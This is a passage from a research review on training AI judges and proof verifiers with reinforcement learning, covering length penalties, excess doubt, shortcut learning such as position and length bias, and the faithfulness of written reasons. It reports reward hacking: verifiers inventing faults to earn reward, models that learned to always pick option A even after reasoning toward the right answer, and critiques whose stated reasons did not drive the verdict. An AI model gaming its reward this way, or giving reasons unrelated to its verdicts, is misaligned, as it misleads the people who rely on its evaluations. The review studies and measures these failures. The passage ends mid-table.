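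After training, the judge wrote 22 to 33 percent fewer tokens than before, and its success rate at finding failing inputs rose from 40.6 to 62.7 percent. Other parts of the training may have contributed to the reduction in length.

### Soft budgets

A different penalty leaves critiques alone until they pass a set length. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, used one to train models that choose among given options, for example when checking a tool call or verifying another model's answer. The models assign a probability to each option, and they can reason for up to 4,096 tokens first. The reward is

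r = S(after reasoning) − S(before reasoning) − 0.0001 · max(0, ℓ − B)

S scores how well the probabilities match the correct answer, and B is the budget in tokens. A trace that reaches the 4,096-token limit loses about 0.10 with B = 3,072 and about 0.36 with B = 512. Shortening a trace that is already under budget doesn't raise the reward, so the penalty doesn't push the model to collapse to very short traces.

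The table shows the results for the 4B model. DecisionPivot consists mostly of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, and the model must get both right. The other columns come from a broader set of 2,986 held-out decisions.

| Training | DecisionPivot accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Traces that finish | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 74.4 | 89.5% | 1,140 |
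| Budget of 512 | 52.9 | 74.6 | 99.7% | 511 |
| Budget of 2,048 | 59.2 | 74.3 | 99.3% | 677 |
| Budget of 3,072 | 59.9 | 74.8 | 99.3% | 722 |
| No length penalty | 61.7 | 74.5 | 91.6% | 1,186 |

The 512-token budget lowered the DecisionPivot score by 7.5 points but didn't lower held-out accuracy. A developer who checked only the broader held-out set would have concluded that shortening the reasoning did no harm. Testing a judge only on RewardBench, where many comparisons need little reasoning, could hide a similar loss.

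With the 3,072-token budget, the model was almost as accurate as it was before reinforcement learning. It scored 1.8 points lower than the model trained without a penalty, but about a third of the unpenalized model's traces on DecisionPivot never finished, compared with a tenth under the budget.

The 9B model benefited most, because it often got stuck in repetitive loops. Before reinforcement learning, 45.9 percent of its held-out traces finished within the limit. After training with a 3,072-token budget, 93.9 percent did, and the average length fell from 2,494 to 868 tokens. Its DecisionPivot accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.9 percent. The 27B model already finished 97.2 percent of its traces, in 313 tokens on average, and barely changed.

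The length penalty itself seems to have stopped the loops. In tests on an earlier checkpoint, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the reward for good probabilities with random noise, and nearly all traces still finished. Without the penalty, traces were longer and more failed to finish.

The gains and losses fell on different problems. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on DecisionPivot problems that the 9B model had previously failed to finish, but fell by 3.4 points on those it had finished after 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. A tighter budget of 2,048 tokens increased that loss to 5.8 points. The penalty therefore removed unproductive text, but it also cut into long computations that the model had been completing. DecisionPivot tests tasks such as applying policies and checking schedules, so these losses are most relevant to judges that must work through a calculation, and are only weak evidence about judging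 chat.

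## Does the training make judges doubt too much?

Nobody has shown that the training makes judges doubt too much. One trained judge expresses hesitation in its written output more often than the model it started from, and one proof verifier accepted fewer sound proofs after training on verdicts alone. But both kinds of training also raised accuracy, so some of the extra doubt was probably useful. No published experiment on judges separates useful doubt from needless doubt.

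### More hesitation than the starting model

The evidence on hesitation comes from RRM-32B, the larger judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*. Its developers had RRM-32B and its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, judge pairs of answers. They sorted keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively" into four groups and measured the share of outputs that contained keywords from each group.

| Pattern | Starting model | RRM-32B |
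|---|---|---|
| Reflection (checking or revisiting earlier steps) | 52.75% | 63.28% |
| Transition (changing perspective or strategy) | 33.73% | 40.63% |
| Comparison (weighing options against each other) | 85.29% | 89.84% |
| Breakdown (splitting the problem into parts) | 16.86% | 8.40% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of 510 and 512 outputs, and chance would rarely produce the gap in reflection with samples that large. But more than half of the starting model's outputs already contained reflection, so most of the reflection came from earlier training.

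Longer critiques could also explain much of the increase. The count records only whether a keyword appears, so a longer critique is more likely to qualify even if it has no more hesitation per sentence. If keywords appeared at random at a constant rate per token, making the starting model's critiques a third longer would raise its reflection share from 53 to about 63 percent, and making them a quarter longer would explain the rise in transitions. Extra length can't explain why breakdown halved, though, so training did change how the judge approaches a comparison.

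### Two critiques that keep reconsidering

The researchers also print excerpts from two comparisons, with critiques by both models. In one, a user wants code that tests for powers of three without loops or recursion. The starting model looks at each answer once, rejects the second because its bitwise method doesn't work for powers of three, and picks the first. RRM-32B writes "wait" at least five times in its critique. It tests code on examples, considers a solution that neither answer offers, and twice repeats that it may be missing something and should think again. It picks the second answer only after noting that the prompt forbids calling both answers bad.

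In the other comparison, described earlier, RRM-32B switches from exponentiation to multiplication. The starting model interprets the instruction as exponentiation and prefers the first answer despite finding a subtraction error in it. If the error is real, the second answer may deserve to win, but in the printed part of its critique, RRM-32B reverses the verdict because of the ambiguity, not the error.

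According to the paper, this repeated reconsideration makes judgments more accurate. However, the excerpts don't include the correct labels, so it is unclear whether reconsidering led to the right verdict in either case. Some back-and-forth is also to be expected, because both comparisons require choosing between flawed answers or uncertain readings.

The smaller judge, RRM-7B, became steadily more accurate in every RewardBench category during this kind of training. But a judge's overall accuracy can rise even if some of its rechecking does harm, because training may also improve its initial assessment.

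### Why counting "wait" isn't enough

Sometimes a critique expresses doubt because the prompt requires it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instruct their proof verifier to discuss the steps it doubted and, for those that turn out to be correct, to explain why it doubted them at first. Counting keywords that signal doubt in its critiques would largely measure the effect of that instruction.

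Where the checking occurs also matters. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, trained a 4B model to solve problems with GRPO and found the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer. As accuracy improved, checking words became more common both before and after that point. The earlier checks may have helped the model find the answer, but the later ones couldn't improve it because it was already correct.

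Wei and colleagues also found that correct outputs repeated their answer more often than incorrect outputs to the same question. When this happens, GRPO can reinforce the rechecking along with the answer. Nobody has reported whether judges also recheck more when their verdicts are correct.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes of strategy, using GPT-4o to label more than a million reasoning traces. Such changes appeared in 6.31 percent of traces and didn't become more common during GRPO training. Training may therefore add the language of checking without adding real changes of approach, although the two teams studied different models.

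These changes of strategy often accompanied wrong answers. On maths problems, a 1.5B model was right in 14.4 percent of traces with a change and 32.7 percent of those without. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature cut this 18-point gap to 8, so much of it probably reflects harder problems. Yet when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model to reconsider and answer again, its accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Reconsidering can therefore help a model, even if it tends to do worse when it changes strategy unprompted.

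Written doubt doesn't always affect the verdict, either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that doubted too little. They listed evidence on both sides of a claim and then ruled for one side, although their instructions allowed a verdict that favoured neither.

### Invented faults

A judge can also doubt a good piece of work by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues' verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. At first, they rewarded the verifier only for its format and score:

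R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score from a human expert.

Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that identifies this error and outputs 0 earns the full reward. A verifier that overlooks the error but outputs 0 because it wrongly claims the proof omits a case earns the same reward. If the proof were sound, the false claim would reduce the verifier's reward, because the low score would be wrong. Inventing faults therefore earns more reward when more of the training proofs are flawed.

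To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They used these grades to train a second model, called a meta-verifier, by reinforcement learning. The meta-verifier's grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s|. Because the factors are multiplied, a correct score based on an invented fault receives no reward if the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0.

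The average grade on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. Each analysis was graded 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that even before the change, at most 15 percent of the analyses received a 0 for being wholly unfounded.

The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the meta-verifier that graded the analyses also supplied the training reward. The result shows that rewarding only the scores left room for improvement, but without a grade from before reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that this training made invented faults more common.

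Prompted models also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models' proof evaluations with experts' annotations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3 percent of flawed proofs but gave adequate reasons for only 55.1 percent. Some of the inadequate reasons may have been incomplete rather than invented.

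### Rejecting sound proofs

Kong and colleagues also provide the closest before-and-after evidence of excessive doubt. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a general model, to verify proofs and tested several versions on 94 held-out proofs. Each of the last two versions in the table adds training data to the one above it.

| Version | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Average of the two |
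|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 68.3% |
| More sound proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% |

Training on verdicts alone mainly made the verifier more likely to reject proofs. It caught many more flawed proofs but accepted fewer sound ones, so the average improved by only 2.5 points. The drop in accepted sound proofs could be due to chance, since it amounts to about five proofs if half the test set is sound. But the acceptance rate for sound proofs also stayed below its starting level in the next two versions.

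Kong and colleagues blame the training data. Their experts labelled difficult proofs, most of which were flawed, and a verifier trained on them learns that rejection is usually right. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the results to the training data. Acceptance rose to 81.4 percent, and the verifier still rejected far more flawed proofs than before training.

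This suggests that the excess rejection came mostly from the mix of labels, and that developers can fix it without giving up reinforcement learning or written critiques. The repaired proofs may also have helped by showing the verifier sound versions of arguments it had seen with errors. Rewarding good reasons barely changed acceptance, so checking for invented faults doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

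More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.4 percent of sound proofs at the "high" reasoning setting and 78.9 percent at the higher "xhigh" setting. At "xhigh", it rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as customary omissions and harmless notation.

This kind of strictness mainly affects judges that grade one answer at a time. A pairwise judge has to pick a winner, so being equally harsh on both answers doesn't necessarily change its verdict.

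### Counting changed verdicts

A direct test would compare the first verdict a judge commits to in its critique with its final verdict, and count how often it switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right, before and after training. No published study appears to have done this for a trained judge. CAMEL comes close, but its first verdict comes before any written reasoning, and its accuracy figures show only the net effect of reflection.

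Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, made a similar count for eight reasoning models on maths problems. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in a trace, then checked whether each was correct. More than 90 percent of the reflections between candidates left the answer unchanged, and in most of the models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

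Finding the first verdict in a critique may be harder than finding a number in a maths solution. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) notes that models answering multiple-choice questions sometimes argue for an option without naming it, so its method also treats words that introduce a summary or a reflection as signs of a decision.

Researchers could instead stop the critique at several points and force a verdict at each one, but a verdict forced just after a "wait" might reflect a doubt that the judge was about to resolve. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) found a similar effect when they inserted a false correction into maths traces that had already reached the right answer. The model's answer was right 32.2 percent of the time when they forced it immediately afterwards, and 93.6 percent of the time when they let the model continue.

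The measured rate of overthinking also depends on the starting point. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the first point at which a forced answer is correct, and counts harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong. That method would be unreliable for a judge with only two options. A judge that guessed at random at five points, the last being its final verdict, would appear to abandon a correct verdict in 47 percent of comparisons. Researchers should therefore start from the judge's first verdict, correct or not, and count changes in both directions.

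In this invented example, a judge evaluates 100 comparisons before training. Two training recipes then produce judges X and Y, which evaluate the same comparisons.

| First verdict → final verdict | Before training | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 64 | 72 | 78 |
| Right → wrong | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| First verdicts right | 68 | 80 | 80 |
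| Final verdicts right | 70 | 76 | 88 |

Both trained judges are more accurate than before, and both change their verdict 12 times. Reconsidering gives judge X a net loss of four correct verdicts and judge Y a net gain of eight. Before training, the net gain was two. Judge X therefore doubts too much even though training made it more accurate, and counting how often each judge writes "wait" might not distinguish it from judge Y.

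A real study would need more than 100 comparisons, because Judge X's eight losses and four gains could easily be chance. At the same rates, it would take more than 300 comparisons to make chance an unlikely explanation. Labels also vary randomly between runs. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, reports that rerunning a judge flips 6 to 9 percent of its labels.

Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model had reached a correct maths answer and sampled four new continuations from each, to account for variation between them. They chose the points without looking at how each original trace ended. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but all four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 cases. The same procedure would work for judges if researchers also sampled continuations from wrong first verdicts, to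 count how often further reasoning corrects them.

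## What shortcuts can a judge learn instead of evaluating?

A judge can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the label in its training data, such as an answer's position, length or formatting, or signs of how developers produced the worse answer. Position is the best measured of these. In J1, reinforcement learning made verdicts less dependent on answer order but left substantial position bias. Most of the evidence for the other shortcuts comes from models that write no critique or that learned to judge in other ways, and some of these shortcuts are still hypotheses.

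### Why judging invites shortcuts

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that it evaluated them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that developers of maths models avoid this problem by dropping multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Developers of pairwise judges can't do that, because choosing between two answers is the task. Yet rewarding only the verdict was still the dominant way to train judges in September 2026, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). *R-Align* (2026) found that RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for correct verdicts more often than Qwen3-14B did. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but ordinary mistakes can too.

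A cue such as length can improve a judge's accuracy in training even if the judge also evaluates. Suppose a judge can settle 60 of 100 pairs by evaluating them and has to guess on the other 40, so it gets about 80 right. If the longer answer is better in 30 of those 40 pairs, a judge that picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure gets 90 right, and training reinforces the habit. On new pairs where the longer answer is better in only 10 of the 40, the same judge gets 70 right, about 10 fewer than if it had guessed on those 40.

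GRPO learns about verdicts mainly from these unsure cases, because a group whose samples all agree gives no signal about the verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its judge, which was built on Gemma 4, had all samples choose the same side in 78 percent of groups. A cue could help most in the remaining 22 percent, although this is inferred from the algorithm rather than measured.

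A judge may not learn a shortcut from a cue that only weakly predicts the correct verdict. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to call a tool could respond to superficial cues in the prompt instead of working out whether they needed the tool. The shortcut became stronger as the cue predicted the task more reliably, and it largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80 percent. The threshold could be different for judges, because a judge that can't tell two answers apart may have only the cue to rely on.

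### Answer order

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so a judge that reverses its verdict after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. In an extreme case from *FormalRewardBench* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a theorem-proving model used as a judge, picked the correct proof 94.9 percent of the time when it came first and 9.8 percent when it came second.

If the better answer came first in most training pairs, a judge could earn a high reward by always picking the first. Developers can prevent this by shuffling the answers or by showing each pair in both orders, as Whitehouse and colleagues did for J1. Position then no longer predicts which answer is better, but the ordinary verdict reward does little to remove a position preference the judge already had, because on a pair it can't evaluate, always picking the first answer earns half the reward on average,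 the same as guessing.

One variant of J1 therefore rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders. The table shows the 8B results on PPE Correctness, in percent. The "right in neither" column is derived from the other accuracy figures.

| Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both | Right in neither | Verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 54.1 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 44.1 |
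| One random order per pair | 58.3 / 57.6 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 59.2 / 58.4 | 39.1 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, with consistency reward | 58.4 / 58.2 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning cut reversals from 44.1 to about 37 percent, and showing the judge the second order as well made no further difference on this benchmark. The consistency reward cut reversals to 28.7 percent and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1 to 43.9 percent. The judge became more consistent, but its accuracy in a single order barely changed, because the share judged correctly in neither order also rose, by 5.8 points.

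The reward itself may explain this. Consider a pair the judge can't evaluate, and suppose that the longer answer is better half the time:

| How the judge picks | Average reward per verdict | Average consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always the longer answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The consistency reward makes position the worst basis for a choice. But it is highest for any rule based on the answers themselves, even a useless one, so it could replace a position shortcut with a length shortcut. It is an open question whether this happened in J1, because the accuracy figures would look the same whatever rule the judge had adopted.

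The consistency reward also did not always remove the preference for one position. On JudgeBench, the J1 model trained on both orders was right 63.1 percent of the time in one order and 51.4 percent in the other. With the consistency reward, the figures were 52.3 and 64.6 percent, a gap about as large but in favour of the opposite order. Both gaps are too large to be chance among 350 pairs, so the favoured position may depend on random differences between training runs.

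Later judges have adopted similar methods. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning raised order consistency by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.3 points for a method that trains for consistency directly. *MJ1* (2026), a judge for tasks that combine text and images, uses J1's consistency reward with less computation. After the judge writes its observations, the training software swaps the names of the two answers throughout that text, and the judge redoes only the evaluation and scores. This tests whether order affects that last stage, but the reward might miss any bias that order introduced into the observations, because the swapped text would still contain it.

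### Grading answers one at a time

The pointwise J1 avoids position bias. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version ranked the answers correctly in 53.8 percent of pairs and gave tied scores in another 9.4 percent. The best 8B pairwise judge was correct in both orders for only 43.9 percent of pairs.

The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, so two similar answers can easily tie. Whitehouse and colleagues count ties as failures. They found that averaging the scores from several samples reduces ties, which makes sense because averages are less likely to be equal.

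The pointwise judge's lead comes mostly from how the benchmark scores uncertain verdicts. When a pairwise judge is unsure, swapping the answers can reverse its verdict, and the pair then counts as wrong. An unsure pointwise judge gives each answer the same score in either order, so it gets some of those pairs right by luck. If a coin toss broke its ties, the pointwise judge would be right in about 58.5 percent of pairs, almost exactly the pairwise judges' accuracy in a single order. The same calculation for the 70B judges gives 71.9 percent for pointwise and 72.6 percent for pairwise. A pointwise judge can also favour long or heavily formatted answers, as a pairwise judge can.

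### Swapping the answers for other trained judges

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several trained judges with the answers in one fixed order, in the reverse order and in a random mixture of the two. PPE-IFEval checks whether a judge can tell which answer follows instructions such as a word limit. The last column is the largest difference between the three orderings, averaged over six tests.

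| Judge | RewardBench Chat, two orders | PPE-IFEval, two orders | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 73.9 / 82.1 | 29.6 / 75.8 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen | 87.1 / 82.7 | 52.8 / 54.7 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5-Instruct | 82.1 / 82.4 | 54.8 / 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 87.4 / 88.7 | 70.8 / 67.2 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 89.9 / 88.4 | 71.8 / 71.0 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval changed by 46 points when the order of the answers was reversed. With the order randomized, it scored 51.0 percent, about the same as guessing, so it seems to choose by position when it can't tell the answers apart. But both RM-R1 judges were also close to chance on this test, and the order hardly affected them, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the bias.

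The starting model doesn't explain the difference either. RRM-7B and the first RM-R1 judge in the table both began as the 7B DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen and had the same verdict reward, so the difference must come from something else, such as their training pairs or prompts. Without results for that starting model, it's unclear whether RRM's training created the bias or only failed to remove it.

Xu and colleagues partly credit the stability of their judge, Rubric-ARM, to shuffling the answers during reinforcement learning. But Rubric-RM, which learned by imitation without reinforcement learning, was already nearly as stable. Both judges compare the answers against a written list of criteria, which may matter more than the shuffling.

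Models that weren't trained as judges also show position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half when each pair appeared in both orders. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B.

### When position predicts the reward

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, August 2026) shows what can happen when developers don't balance the order, though its models solved maths problems rather than judged. The researchers turned school maths problems into 1,266 questions with four options, then used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on two versions of them. The correct option could appear anywhere in the first version but was always option A in the second. Every reward was factually correct,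 but in the second version a model could earn all of it by choosing A.

On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 percent after ordinary training. After the biased training, it chose A 99 percent of the time and scored 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut and stayed accurate.

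Some models still worked out the correct number in their reasoning and then chose A. Mishra and colleagues found this in 19 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs when a program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and in 66 percent when GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods found almost no such cases after ordinary training.

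The shortcut also appeared in other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose option A 77 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options removed the shortcut from some models but not others.

The shortcut was unusually easy to learn because position predicted the correct answer perfectly and the first stage of training rewarded a bare letter with no reasoning. A model could have learned to choose A before it was rewarded for any answer that followed reasoning. Most judges instead write a critique from the start of training, and their developers can shuffle the answers so that position doesn't predict which is correct.

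The experiment shows that training can teach the wrong rule even when the reward is correct on every example. It also suggests that a judge with a learned shortcut could write a critique that correctly identifies the better answer and then choose the other one.

### Length and formatting

Shuffling the answers can't remove a length cue, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the label. Markdown headers were related to the label in the factuality questions, and a teacherly opening phrase predicted it in maths. In safety, an apologetic refusal raised the odds by a factor of 161. Some of these features are legitimate evidence, since refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. The search also involved no judge, so it doesn't show whether judges use these cues.

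In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) show how such cues can mislead a scalar reward model. They trained one from Qwen3-4B on human preferences. It scored 91.3 percent on RM-Bench's easy comparisons but 41.3 percent, worse than guessing, on the hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer. They then rewrote the preferred answers in the training data to neutralise formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, and gave less weight to pairs where this changed the model's preference. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose to 50.0 percent. The result shows that a model can learn to rely on style from preference labels, but these models write no critique, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning judge would learn the same thing.

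The clearest example from a trained reasoning judge is a single case in *RM-R1*, in which Chen and colleagues gave two 14B judges a pair of answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven symptoms without explanation. Answer B describes the disease, explains seven symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor. The judge trained without example critiques picked A without checking the medical claims. It praised A as comprehensive, clear and well organised, and called B's explanation possibly unnecessary. The other judge, RM-R1, put accuracy first and picked B, the answer labelled as better.

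Chen and colleagues conclude that the first judge focuses on superficial features. Its critique does focus on them, but the case is weak evidence of a learned shortcut, because reinforcement learning would have penalised this verdict and the untrained model might also have praised A's organisation. The medical difference between A and B is also less clear than the paper suggests. A includes vision loss, which RM-R1 wrongly counted against it, and swelling of the hands and feet, a classic early sign that isn't among B's seven headings.

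### Altering the answers

A more systematic test is to plant a cue in an answer and check whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. For most biases, a language model rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as a citation or a confident tone from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. The researchers then measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

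| Judge | Length | Position | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B, fine-tuned to judge) | 23.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned to judge) | 51.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a judge may encourage it to rely on superficial cues. Model size explains at least part of the result, because the small general models did about as badly as Selene. The fine-tuned judges in this comparison also weren't trained with the verdict-reward recipes used for J1 or RM-R1.

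The percentages also include some ordinary instability. After the changes, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, which a cue favouring the worse answer shouldn't cause. Its net loss was about 2 percent of all comparisons. Prometheus had a net loss of 20 percent, so its sensitivity to the cues is much harder to dismiss as instability.

A judge that never changed its verdict would pass this test, so researchers also need alterations that should change the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether a response meets a written criterion. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and reversed the response, so that the correct verdict reversed too. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. Some of the altered responses may have been faulty, but the researchers had also found that the wording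 of the criterion was related to the verdict. A judge can apparently guess whether a response will meet a criterion without paying much attention to the response.

### Traces of how developers made the worse answer

Synthetic training pairs may contain cues that don't exist in ordinary answers. The Skywork data had one, the formatting marker that Chen and colleagues found in rejected answers and removed before training RM-R1. Other possible traces are hypotheses:

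- For 17,000 of J1's pairs, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request. It may therefore share fewer words with the original, and a judge could count matching words instead of assessing the answer.
- The worse maths solutions in J1's data are samples that reached a wrong result. If they tend to be longer or more hesitant than the correct solutions, a judge could choose by length or tone without checking the maths.
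- Some of RM-R1's worse programs contain inserted bugs. A judge might learn to spot a line that doesn't match the surrounding code, which would help less with bugs that programmers make naturally.

J1's results fit the first hypothesis but don't establish it. Training raised the 70B judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7 to 72.9 percent. Its agreement with human votes between chatbot replies rose only from 65.9 to 66.3 percent, even though most of its training pairs came from chat requests. A cue that works only on synthetic pairs would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent human votes, which limit how well any judge can score. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, agreed with the human votes only 68.0 percent of the time.

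Developers could test whether the answers alone give away the label by training a small classifier to predict which of two answers is labeled better, with the request hidden. If it did much better than chance, they could remove the features it relied on and check whether the judge's verdicts changed. The second step is necessary because the classifier could also beat chance by detecting answers that are visibly bad whatever the request was.

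### Making a cue useless

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) balances the training data so that a cue points to the wrong answer as often as the right one, and a model gains nothing by following it. This extends the idea behind shuffling to other cues, but developers have to know which cues to balance.

Zhou and colleagues instead create worse answers that contain the planted feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, then train a judge on them by reinforcement learning. They report less bias and little loss of general accuracy. However, if the feature appears mostly in worse answers, the judge could learn the opposite shortcut and distrust any answer that has it. Their test might not detect this, because they usually plant the feature in the worse answer there too. A fair test also needs pairs where the better answer has the feature, because a judge with the opposite shortcut would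 fail on those.

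## Do the critiques still give good reasons for the verdicts?

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse even as its verdicts improve. Two teams found this in 2026, although one saw little change in a smaller judge. In the other team's experiment, this training more than tripled the share of reasons that merely praised one answer. Both teams largely fixed the problem by rewarding a correct verdict only when good reasons came with it.

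### Poor reasons and unfaithful reasons

A reason is poor if it is false, vague or beside the point, which anyone can check by reading the two answers. A reason is unfaithful if something else led the judge to its verdict, which is harder to check because it requires an experiment on the judge.

A reason can be poor, unfaithful, both or neither, as these invented cases for the Schrödinger pair show:

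| | The reason led to the verdict | Something else led to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reason | The judge notices B's wrong term and picks A because of it | The judge mentions B's wrong term but would have picked A anyway, because A came first |
| Poor reason | The judge finds A more elegant and picks it for that | The judge calls A more elegant but picked it because it came first |

Most experiments on trained judges measure poor reasons. A sound but unfaithful critique would pass all of those tests.

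### Matching a judge's reasons with experts' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced rationale consistency, the share of human experts' specific reasons that a judge's critique recovers. They took the reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences in writing. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into single points, merge duplicates and drop vague remarks, such as a bare statement that one answer is better. They told it to keep only points about faults. The resulting test has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points (4.37 on average).

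The judge under test lists exactly five reasons, in order of importance, before its verdict. A second model compares this list with the experts' reasons. It gives each match a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the judge identified the same fault with its key details, and 0 means the judge missed the fault, contradicted it or mentioned it only vaguely. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the experts' reasons, so a catch-all complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't count more than once.

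For comparison k, let Sₖ be the highest total score that this rule allows, and Hₖ the number of experts' reasons. Over N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a 100-character limit. Experts preferred answer B. They noted that A leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the character limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also picked B and made three of these four points, scoring 0.75. The smaller o3-mini picked B too but scored 0. It praised B for using emoji and for stating in a heading that its ads are under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length of A's ads. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, though only if the hashtags count.

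The best of the 19 general models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4. That may be better than it sounds, because two careful readers can notice different faults. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching, so the matching is stable, but the experts' lists may still be incomplete. Scoring one expert's reasons against another's would show how much room for improvement a score of 0.4 leaves.

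### What training on verdicts did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3, starting from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They rewarded one version for the verdict alone and the other for both the verdict and the reasons. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled the faults in each listed reason.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
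|---|---|---|---|
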